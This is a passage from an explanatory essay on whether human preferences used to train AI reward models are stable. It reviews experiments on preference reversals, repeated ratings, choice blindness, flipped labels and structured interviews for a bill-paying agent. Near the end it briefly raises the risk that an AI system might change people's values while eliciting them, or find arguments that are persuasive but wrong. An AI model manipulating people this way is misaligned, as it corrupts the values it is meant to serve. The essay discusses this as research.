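There are good reasons to take this seriously. Most of us have disliked a food, a job or a piece of software at first and later formed a firm opinion of it. Participants in experiments often get only one attempt at an unfamiliar task, and people would look just as confused in their first game of chess. Economists also find the theory that people choose consistently very useful. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986), Plott conceded that direct tests can reject the theory but said no alternative accomplished as much.

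Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology to explain only mistakes, as if consistent choices needed no explanation. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls Kahneman's comparison with eyesight. People use blur to judge distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog but helps them judge correctly on clear days. Similarly, the habits that produce a preference reversal may also produce ordinary, sensible-looking choices.

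Market experiments can test the hypothesis because participants can repeat the same decision and see what it earns them. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) found the usual reversals in the first round of an auction, but after five rounds people's bids generally agreed with their choices. In other experiments, researchers traded with inconsistent participants until they lost money, as Lichtenstein had described to her student. The participants soon became consistent and stayed consistent on new bets.

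But the rules of an auction can make reversals disappear without anyone learning what they prefer. In many of these auctions, the person who asks the least sells her bet at the second-lowest price asked, which becomes the market price. Suppose five people ask $2.50, $3, $5, $6 and $8 for the long shot, and $3.20, $3.30, $3.40, $3.50 and $3.60 for the safe bet. The person in the middle asks $5 for the long shot and $3.40 for the safe bet, but the market prices are $3 and $3.30. If everyone copies the market prices in the next round, they will all ask more for the safe bet, whichever bet they prefer.

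Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, avoided this by using the middle price. Their 175 participants priced two bets in six rounds of auctions and later chose between them. In the first round of selling, 49 people showed the usual reversal and 10 the opposite one. By the sixth round, the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total rose from 59 to 61. When people named buying prices instead, the numbers barely changed. Practice did shrink another inconsistency, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it.

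Longer practice can create a new inconsistency. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a little experience removed the usual reversal, but more experience produced the opposite one. Their participants mostly lowered their bids after bad results and showed little sign of copying the market price.

In Tufano's auctions for the vinegar drink, however, bids moved towards each group's own price. He had assigned people to 32 groups at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes. In the first round, a person's group accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, close to the 16% that chance alone would produce. By the sixth, it accounted for 57%. Within each group, people seemed to be settling on a value, as Plott predicted, but different groups settled on different values for the same drink.

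These results count against the strong version of Plott's hypothesis, that practice reliably leads people to preferences they already had, but they are compatible with a weaker version. Practice clearly corrects some mistakes, especially when a mistake quickly costs money, and a few rounds in a laboratory are little practice compared with years of buying groceries.

### When nobody can practise

Slovic's and Plott's theories both predict that people's answers about unfamiliar situations will be unstable. Slovic thinks people build an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, while Plott thinks they need practice to discover their preference, which they lack in a new situation. A test that found unstable answers therefore wouldn't show which theory is right.

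Plott's hypothesis implies that before recording a label, designers should give respondents practice, show them the results of their choices and give those choices real consequences. In Slovic's view, however, practice is another influence on the answer, and designers have to decide openly which influences they want. Some researchers have used this idea to design interviews in which the interviewer helps the respondent work out a preference.

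Plott's cure would be hard to apply to an agent that pays bills. Its owner may see three suspicious invoices in ten years, and if the agent holds payment on one, she may never find out whether paying would have been safe. Designers could show her fifty simulated invoices in an afternoon, but they would have to decide how many were fraudulent and how often a late payment led to missed medication. If half the simulated invoices were fraudulent, she would learn to hold payments, and her new consistency would partly reflect the designers' guess about the fraud rate. The simulation would help more if the designers had real figures for both rates.

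### What a change of wording can prove

An experiment can show that people's answers depend on how a question is worded without showing which answer is right. In a problem that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 lives. When asked to choose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a gamble that would save 200 on average, 72% of one group chose the certain programme. When another group read that 400 people would certainly die under that programme, 22% chose it. These percentages don't help a designer decide which wording to train on.

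Respondents can sometimes say which answer they stand by. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described an informal test that asked people whether a theatregoer who had lost a ticket, or the same amount of cash, would buy a ticket. People who first said they wouldn't replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after answering the question about cash. People who answered the cash question first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. But when he showed people their conflicting answers to the disease problem, they didn't know what to say, and neither wording seemed closer to what they really thought.

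People whose answers change with the wording may still have a preference. The business students had no firm price for a keyboard, but they knew they valued it more than a trackball. In another of the noise experiments, the anchor changed how much people wanted to be paid but not how they ranked the noise against missing a bus or having a blood test. Designers who need only a ranking can therefore use answers from people who can't reliably put a number on each option.

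Most people's answers can be stable even when the order of the facts changes the overall result. Suppose 90% of people say "hold" if fraud is mentioned first and 70% if medicine is. If each person would give one definite answer to each version, at least 60% would say "hold" to both, and between 20% and 40% would change their answer with the order. A designer has to put both versions to the same people to find out whose answers are stable.

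## Repeated and altered questions in data used to train AI

Survey researchers were asking the same people the same question repeatedly long before reward models existed. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides between interviews. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas more people would have switched over the longer period if they had been slowly changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered as if tossing a coin. The idea of non-attitudes comes from this work. If he was right, half the people without an opinion switch between any two interviews, so a switching rate of 30% means that 60% have no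 opinion.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that a vague question can draw different answers from someone whose opinion never changes. When he allowed for error from vague questions, people's opinions looked much more stable. Researchers who ask people to rate AI replies more than once face the same problem, because a changed rating may reflect a vague question rather than a changed opinion. Few have the data to study this, since, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same reply twice in widely used sets of labels.

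### One kidney and two patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two online studies that asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions, and people could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repetition harder to notice. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions, who were probably more diligent than the rest.

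In one easy pair, both patients would gain 10 years of life, but the first had waited seven years and had a normal weight, while the second had waited one year and was morbidly obese. The first patient received 99.5% of the choices. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The choices split 53% to 47%.

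For each pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often people made their usual choice. The average was at least 99% for each of the six easy pairs. For the four pairs where fewer than 75% of choices agreed, it was between 86% and 90%, so 10% to 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. They give a wider range of 10% to 18% in their abstract.

This measure slightly overstates consistency, because someone who chose at random 20 times would still score about 59% on average. If a person were asked a hard question only twice, their answers would also differ more often than these figures suggest, roughly one time in five, judging from the averages and spread in the second study. Some people always made the same choice on a hard pair, and others split their choices evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on all six pairs.

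Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers in the second study, since their slower answers were no more consistent. Consistency was 93.1% for all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. On the hard pairs, people also took longer when they went against their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for the others.

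People seem to have changed their answers because the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each fact, then added up the weights to give every patient a score. On the hard pairs, people were more consistent when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this link may be circular, because the repeated pairs supplied about a fifth of the answers used to estimate the weights, and changing answers on a pair would itself pull the two scores together. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time without changing her mind.

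The researchers also asked whether people changed their whole way of deciding. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Comparing these figures directly is unfair because each model of the same person was trained on a single session, while the models of different people were trained on much more data, from all their sessions. For an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The gap between 89% and 80% could come from people occasionally changing their answers on close calls.

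Preferences between chatbot replies may be less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one reply only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. In some of the other cases, they may have chosen "about the same" the second time, which the form also offered. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports steadier answers, but people were rating how alike two replies were, which is more a description than a preference. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale.

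### Conflicting ratings in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two sets of ratings that other researchers had collected. The first came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated their replies. People moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The second came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI, most of them borderline, for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

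Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs from PluriHarms (36%).

They also report that a typical PRISM respondent gave conflicting ratings on more than half of similar pairs. This higher figure seems to come from a much wider count of 43,933 pairs, of which 55% conflicted. That total is close to the 42,306 comparisons between different chatbots that Kirk and colleagues count in PRISM, so the wider count may consist mainly of different replies to the same message. In that case, most of the conflicts are just people preferring one reply to another.

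From the 136 conflicts in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept 44 in which the message, the reply and the chatbot were identical, and sorted them by hand into four types. One type, the measurement artifact, is an answer that reflects carelessness or confusion about the task.

| Type of answer | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
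| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen respondents |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply that agreed with a political opinion, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

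Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 cases for their disagreement, so the 25 non-attitudes among them don't mean that 57% of all labels are empty. They also sorted the cases by content. They called an answer a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might plausibly have about the reply, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk in that category. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, the subject that worries them most, and they classified none of the four as non-attitudes.

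Some of these ratings may not come from separate occasions, as a test of stability over time requires. After the first message in a PRISM conversation, people saw two replies from the same chatbot side by side, and these could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanked a chatbot for advice on investing and rated its reply 100 and 50. She is unlikely to have received that reply word for word in two conversations. If both copies were on the screen together, the lower rating might only mean that she had no use for the second one. Kirk and colleagues separately searched for people who had rated identical replies, which nearly always came from different chatbots answering the same message. They also happened to find 44 cases, in which the ratings differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8.

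PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to study changes of wording. Only seven pairs of requests were similar enough, and one researcher judged that three of them asked for the same thing in different words. Across these three pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The share was 5% for two questions about where a bank's executives had studied and 24% for two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

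But the two reactor requests may not have been equivalent. One version received an average rating 15 points higher than the other, so people as a group seem to have read them differently. The lower-rated version mentioned maximising power output, which may sound like ordinary engineering. Because there were only three pairs, doubt about one of them matters a great deal.

### Dropping the inconsistent respondents

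Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms, leaving out inconsistent respondents reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful.

Li and colleagues assessed respondents' consistency without repeating questions. They measured how widely a person's ratings varied among requests on one topic, then divided this by the variation among random selections of her ratings. They counted a low ratio as consistent. By this measure, someone who rates every request about drugs at 90 looks more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a question about drug safety and 90 to a request for a drug recipe, although the second person may have read the requests more carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately created versions of the same request that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a careful reader's ratings should vary within a topic.

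The half of respondents with lower ratios rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. It could also mean that some people condemn whole topics while others judge each request separately, and neither habit shows that a person lacks opinions.

The figure of 18.6% also seems too high for what it describes. In the detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five people and took the majority verdict. Keeping only the more consistent half of respondents reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11. Together these make 28 of 150, almost exactly the reported figure. Many of the requests were borderline, so a modest shift in the ratings could reverse the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge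 that nobody yet knows whether filtering labels this way would produce a better reward model.

### Choices that someone swapped

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their label. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen reply by itself on a new page and asked why they had picked it. For four of the 20 choices, Wu secretly showed the other reply and told participants they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces, where people noticed only 13% of swaps as they happened.

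A person who doesn't report a swap may still have had a preference. To report it, she has to remember what she read, notice the difference and be willing to mention it. She may have chosen the clearer of two paragraphs and then forgotten its wording, or noticed the swap and assumed the website had made a mistake.

The explanations people wrote suggest that many retained something of their original judgment. Wu used language models to sort the 200 explanations and found that 69 matched the reply the person had chosen, even though the swapped reply was on the screen. Another 42 matched the swapped reply, 71 were too vague to match either, and in 18 the person reported the swap. Nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

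A better test would show people both replies again and ask them to choose. People with no preference would pick the same reply as before about half the time. Wu didn't do this, but lists repeat testing as future work. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these replies only 56% of the time, so many of the preferences were probably weak.

The result also doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since developers normally record a choice when the respondent makes it. But it casts doubt on checking labels by showing respondents their recorded answers and asking them to explain each one. If a designer recorded some answers about the bill-paying agent incorrectly, many respondents may defend them anyway.

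### Training on reversed labels

Wu also reversed labels on purpose to measure how much this harms a reward model. The labels came from a public set of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, collected by the AI company Anthropic. Wu trained two small reward models on this data, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). In separate runs, Wu reversed none of the labels, or a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%.

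Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the reply people preferred. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of labels cut accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% cut it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one.

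Accuracy did not reflect this because it depends only on which reply scores higher. Suppose 90 of 100 labels favour reply A over reply B. If 20% of the labels on each side are reversed, 74 still favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β set to 1, the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher, so accuracy stays the same.

A smaller gap does no harm by itself, because a reward model's scores have no natural unit. More worryingly, with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model picked a different winner from the original model in about 11% of test pairs. Most of these changes also did not show up in accuracy, which fell by 0.9 points, because new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. These figures imply that the model got roughly 6% of pairs newly wrong and 5% newly right.

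To see whether this would affect a chatbot, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random reply, and with half reversed they were no better than random. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the replies were improving. However, Wu judged quality using the reward model trained on the original labels instead of asking people, and this method favours models that resemble that one.

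The damage also depended on which labels Wu reversed. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the smaller model's verdicts, compared with 23% for the pairs with the largest gaps. People also waver most on close calls, but the kidney study found that they still give their usual answer most of the time. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary indecision.

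### Inattention, difficulty and unfamiliarity

A respondent may change her answer because she isn't paying attention, because the options are close, or because she has never thought about the situation. Better pay or shorter sessions might help with inattention, and a "no preference" button would help when the options are close, but someone new to the situation may need more information or practice.

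The kidney study compared easy and hard choices directly. It also gives good evidence against inattention, because careless people would have changed their answers to the easy pairs too. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted conflicting ratings after the fact and did not experimentally control any of the three causes. In Wu's experiment with people, only the swap varied.

None of these studies varied familiarity, but the kidney study provides some indirect evidence about its effect. Hardly anyone has had to decide who gets a kidney, so the easy pairs were presumably as unfamiliar as the hard ones, yet people answered the easy pairs consistently at least 99% of the time. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to make answers unstable when the important facts all favor the same patient. It might still make close calls harder, and people who answered hundreds of questions had time to develop a routine.

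None of the studies asked people to judge an AI agent's actions twice, either. Designers of the bill-paying agent could do so with people who have used such an agent for a year and people who never have. Both groups would judge the same mix of clear and close invoice cases twice, a month apart. If unfamiliarity adds to the instability, the newcomers should change their answers to the close cases more often than the experienced users. The groups should be similar in other ways, such as how much they worry about fraud.

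Repeating some questions is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But 15 repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency precisely, since someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time could easily match their earlier answers on anywhere from 60% to 100% of them. With 100 respondents, the designers would have 1,500 repeats, enough to learn which kinds of invoice people judge inconsistently.

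## Structured interviews and the risk of shaping the answer

Repeating a question can show that a respondent keeps changing her mind about an invoice, but it doesn't help her decide. Decision analysts try to help people decide. They advise companies, governments and patients on difficult choices, and much of their work is finding out what the client wants. Ralph Keeney, a leading figure in the field, described decision analysis in 1982 as a formal version of common sense for problems too complex to solve informally.

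In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) wanted to use these methods in surveys about what nature is worth. They argued that people may care a great deal about a lake without ever having put a dollar value on it. A researcher who asks for that value is therefore helping to build it, like an architect, rather than uncovering it, like an archaeologist. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extended the comparison with a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding common faults in answers that people construct on the spot.

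### One interview, step by step

Suppose an interviewer uses this approach to ask about the bill-paying agent. The interviewer asks what matters to the respondent when a doubtful bill arrives, before mentioning the options of paying or holding. The respondent says she doesn't want to lose money and that she needs her tablets.

Her list is probably too short. In studies published in 2008, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision and then showed them a longer list. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they now called relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. The interviewer therefore suggests objectives that other people have named, such as not being phoned at work. Gregory and colleagues would collect these from three to ten small groups with different interests. But she may accept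 a suggestion only because it sounds sensible, so even this step can add to her values as well as uncover them.

Each objective also needs a measure. For a polluted lake, Gregory and colleagues suggest the number of dead fish per acre of beach. "Missed deliveries" would be a poor measure for the respondent, because a missed delivery hardly matters while her cupboard is full of tablets. When the importance of one item depends on another like this, the interviewer looks for something missing from the list, in this case the number of days without tablets.

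Next, she separates facts from values. A fraud specialist estimates that 15% of invoices like this one are fraudulent, and a pharmacist says how long a replacement delivery would take. The respondent only has to say how bad each result would be. Gregory and colleagues prefer this to teaching every respondent the technical details, which they think most people learn badly.

The interviewer then asks her to compare two harms at a time. She says that losing $400 would be twice as bad as three days without tablets, and three days without tablets would be four times as bad as a phone call at work. If the call counts as 1, the days without tablets count as 4 and the lost money as 8.

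People seem better at such comparisons than at naming sums of money. In a 1979 study that Gregory and colleagues describe, people rated the seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes as a multiple of a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, yet both gave almost the same multiples. For a death from alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89. The groups agreed on how the causes compared, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of about 100.

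To check the numbers, the interviewer asks the interviewee whether losing $400 would be eight times as bad as the phone call. The interviewer also tries a different kind of question, asking what the agent should do with one particular invoice. If the agent pays, the expected harm is 1.2 (a 15% chance of a harm of 8). If it holds the payment and phones, and the interviewee then goes three days without tablets, the harm is 5 (4 for the missed tablets and 1 for the call). Her comparisons imply that the agent should pay, but she says it should hold the payment.

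The interviewer shows the respondent both answers without saying which is right. She may realise that she ignored the 15% and change her choice. Or she may explain that a fraudster who succeeds once will try again. Nobody had put that on the list, so the interviewer adds it and repeats the comparisons. If the respondent has nothing to add and still says "hold", the interviewer should record the conflict.

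Finally, the interviewer varies the numbers to see which ones change the result, which analysts call sensitivity analysis. Paying remains the better option unless the fraud is more than four times as bad as the respondent said. A small error in her comparison therefore wouldn't change the result, but a missing objective might.

An interview like this takes far longer than clicking on one of two replies. Gregory and colleagues planned to question fewer than 100 people, while an ordinary survey might reach thousands. Developers couldn't produce every label this way, but they could use interviews for the few cases where ordinary respondents disagree or waver.

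### When a formal question distorts the answer

Decision analysts often ask people about risks rather than how many times worse one thing is than another. They rely on expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In a standard gamble, a person compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one, and says what chance of the better outcome would make the two options equally attractive. If the worse outcome has a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1, that chance is the utility of the guaranteed outcome. To find a certainty equivalent, the interviewer instead fixes the gamble, and the person names the guaranteed outcome that would be just as good.

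The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent should give the same utility, but often they don't. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, questioned 65 economics students in sessions at least a week apart. The students first compared 24 years in moderately poor health with a gamble between 24 years in full health and death. The median student needed a 68% chance of full health to consider the gamble equally good. In a later session, the researchers offered each student the gamble at their own earlier percentage and asked how many years in poor health would be as good. The consistent answer was 24, but the median answer was 27. If the value of life is proportional to its length, the standard gamble puts the utility of poor health at 0.68, and the certainty equivalent puts it at 0.68 × 24/27 = 0.60. The 2007 version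 of the paper cites an experiment with a much larger gap, in which the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a correction for two habits that prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice, describes. One is loss aversion, which means that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In a standard gamble, they seem to treat the certain outcome as something they already have. Death then counts as a loss, so they demand a high chance of full health before they will risk it. The other habit is that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The corrected utility for a standard gamble is

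w₊(p) / (w₊(p) + λ × w₋(1 − p))

Here p is the person's answer, λ (lambda) is how many times as much a loss counts as a gain, and w₊ and w₋ turn probabilities into the weights people give them for gains and losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, λ is 2.25, w₊(0.68) is about 0.52 and w₋(0.32) is about 0.34. The students' 0.68 then becomes 0.52 / (0.52 + 2.25 × 0.34), or about 0.40.

The correction removed the gap between the two methods in the 2001 experiment but worked less well on the later data. The corrected certainty equivalent is 0.52 × 24/27 = 0.46, so a gap of 0.08 in one direction becomes a gap of 0.06 in the other. The later experiment compared five methods in all, for two health states and three lengths of life. Without correction, 44 of the 60 comparisons between methods showed a significant difference. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates reduced this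 to 33. Using estimates fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15, but that overstates how well the theory works, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same data.

People differ a lot in how strongly they react to losses, so Lipman, Brouwer and Attema measured the two habits separately in each of 99 students in *QALYs without bias?* (2019). They compared the standard gamble with answers about how many healthy years are worth as much as a longer period of illness. After they corrected for these habits, the two methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three health states. They still call for further checks on the corrected values, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

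A simpler remedy may be to avoid offering outcomes that are certain. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility theory works well when every option is risky but fails near certainty for about 40% of people. They also rejected the account of probability weighting on which the correction relies. The Spanish students' answers are consistent with this advice. When they compared a 35% chance of 24 years in poor health with a smaller chance of 24 years in full health, the median answer was 17%, which gives a utility of 0.17/0.35 = 0.49. When they adjusted the number of years instead of the chance, the result was 0.46, which was not significantly different.

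The choice of formula could decide what a payment agent learns. The respondent called losing $400 twice as bad as three days without tablets, so she should accept up to a 50% risk of losing the money to avoid going without them. Suppose that in a standard gamble she accepts only 10%. Taken literally, her answer means that three days without tablets are a tenth as bad as losing $400, so the agent should hold the payment if the chance of fraud is 15%. With the correction, three days without tablets are about 35% as bad as losing $400, so the agent should pay.

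The correction may remove an error or something she cares about. Lipman and colleagues decline to call loss aversion irrational. If a loss would hurt her as much as her answer suggests, the uncorrected number is the better one. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker offered their formula for cases where the analyst can't go back to the person and discuss the inconsistency, so an interviewer who can have that discussion needs the formula less.

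### Do structured interviews help?

Direct tests are scarce. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a training procedure that takes people through practice tasks before they state their preferences about a real problem. The researchers wanted to reduce the prominence effect, in which people give the most important feature more weight when they choose between options than when they decide how much of one feature to give up for another. The resulting weights seemed free of the effect, but the only participants were two managers of oyster habitats.

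Gregory and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. They cited a 1977 review by Robyn Dawes, who found that simple combinations of people's judgments about the parts of an option accurately predicted known overall values. They also cited a 1975 study in which a similar method reduced disagreement between sharply opposed groups. This reduction could mean that the groups had exaggerated their differences, or that the method hid real ones.

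There is far more evidence from medicine, though it concerns looser methods. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain patients' options and usually help them consider what matters to them. In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials of these aids with more than 100,000 participants. People who used the aids knew more, felt clearer about their values, and more often made informed choices that matched those values. But they didn't regret their decisions noticeably less.

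These trials can't show how much the exercises about values contributed, because the aids also gave people facts. A choice may match a patient's stated values because the aid influenced both. Patients were also deciding about a treatment on offer, whereas a respondent instructing an AI agent is deciding about an event that may never happen. Nobody seems to have tested whether a structured interview about an unfamiliar situation predicts what people choose when they face it, or what they later think of the result. A trial could give half of an agent's future owners the interview and the other half a plain question, then record how often people in each group overrule their own instructions.

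### How much help is too much?

Gregory and colleagues admit that every method affects the values it measures, including theirs. They defend the interview for its process, in which the respondent considers everything that matters to her, nobody expects her to be an expert, and a written record lets outsiders see how she reached her answer. In their view, this is the most anyone can ask when there is no earlier value to check the answer against.

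But two careful interviews might lead the same person to different answers, for example because one began with fraud and the other with medicine. The records would show where the interviews diverged, and an interviewer could put both versions to her. If she still couldn't choose, we couldn't use the quality of the interviews to decide between her answers. Gregory and colleagues would also have the analyst return to groups that disagree and ask whether they could accept small changes that bring their totals closer together. This may be good negotiation, but it pressures people to revise what they said.

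How much help an interviewer should give depends partly on how the answer will be used. Payne and colleagues distinguish valuations meant for designing something from those meant for predicting behaviour. A designer who wants a sensible rule for the agent has reason to help people think. If she wants to predict what owners will do when an alert arrives during a meeting, an hour of guided reflection may make the prediction less accurate.

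Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wants to keep the questioner's influence small. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he proposes describing a situation the person has never considered and recording her first reaction. Each question should be short and the first of its kind within some period, such as a week. Otherwise the AI system might change the person's values when it is supposed to be learning them. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone the price of a small violin. Her answers would vary with the time of day and with whether the description included the word "handmade". An AI system that could see all her possible answers would learn a lot from this pattern, but in practice it could ask only one or two questions before her attitude to the violin changed.

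One reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent an answer. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expects them to produce more contradictions than ordinary questions do, but thinks the pattern is informative. Another reader objected that people's opinions usually become more valid when they think for longer, so the first answer might be the tainted one.

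The experiments on wording support this objection. A first reaction can be influenced even without earlier questions. The business students gave quick first answers when they priced a keyboard, and an arbitrary number still affected the prices they gave. A short question gives the designer less opportunity to steer, but the respondent is also less able to notice when it happens.

Armstrong's limit of one or two questions matters less when designers are studying a group. They could ask each of 1,000 people a single question, vary the wording at random, and learn how the wording shifts the average answer. This wouldn't work for an agent that serves one family. Designers could instead record a family member's unprompted answer before the interview and keep it alongside the answer she gives afterward. Comparing the two would at least show them how much the interview changed her answer.

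Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, when they meet inputs unlike their training data. Some also have adversarial examples, inputs that someone has searched for or altered so that the system gets them wrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, sees no reason to expect human values to be immune to these problems, since they too developed in a limited range of circumstances. In a sufficiently strange situation, people's judgments might be close to random. And an AI system that looks for whatever people find most appealing or convincing could find the human equivalent of adversarial examples, such as an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. Giving people time to reflect wouldn't necessarily help, because bad arguments can mislead them as they reflect.

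Other researchers replied that people can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when their intuitions no longer apply. Such reasoning has already worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that people might reach sound judgments given enough time and friendly discussion, but suspects that this may be true of only a few. People can use intuition and reasoning to check each other, but both can fail at once, as when someone reasons her way to what she already wanted to believe.

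A more basic objection is that a person's values can't be wrong by their own standard, so it is unclear why ranking two utterly alien outcomes at random would be a mistake. Dai answers that some values seem less arbitrary than others, and that philosophical reasoning might show which way of extending a person's values is better. This answer is incomplete because it relies on the kind of reasoning he has just called into question. But it still explains why someone might not want an AI system to act on a judgment she made in confusion.

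There is little evidence so far of how soon human values fail in this way. The steady answers to the easy kidney cases suggest that unfamiliarity alone isn't enough to make them fail, but Dai has much stranger situations in mind. His argument is less convincing for the suspicious invoice, which combines two harms that everyone understands. It is more worrying for questions such as whether an imperfect computer copy of a person would still be that person.

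Armstrong uses a similar example in *models of preferences in distant situations*. He suggests that if it is unclear how people's preferences apply to a situation, it might be best to avoid it. He means morally ambiguous situations, not merely new ones. The same idea can help in ordinary cases. If the payment agent reorders tablets two weeks early, it can hold a suspicious invoice without leaving anyone short of medicine, and the designers no longer need to answer their hardest question. This works only when designers foresee the difficulty and can easily avoid it.

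### Interviews led by AI

Interviews with trained analysts are expensive, but researchers can use a chatbot to interview thousands of people at once. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to interview people about questions such as when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. A model then used each person's answers to predict their judgments of new cases. Its predictions were often better than when it used instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. People also said the interview took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

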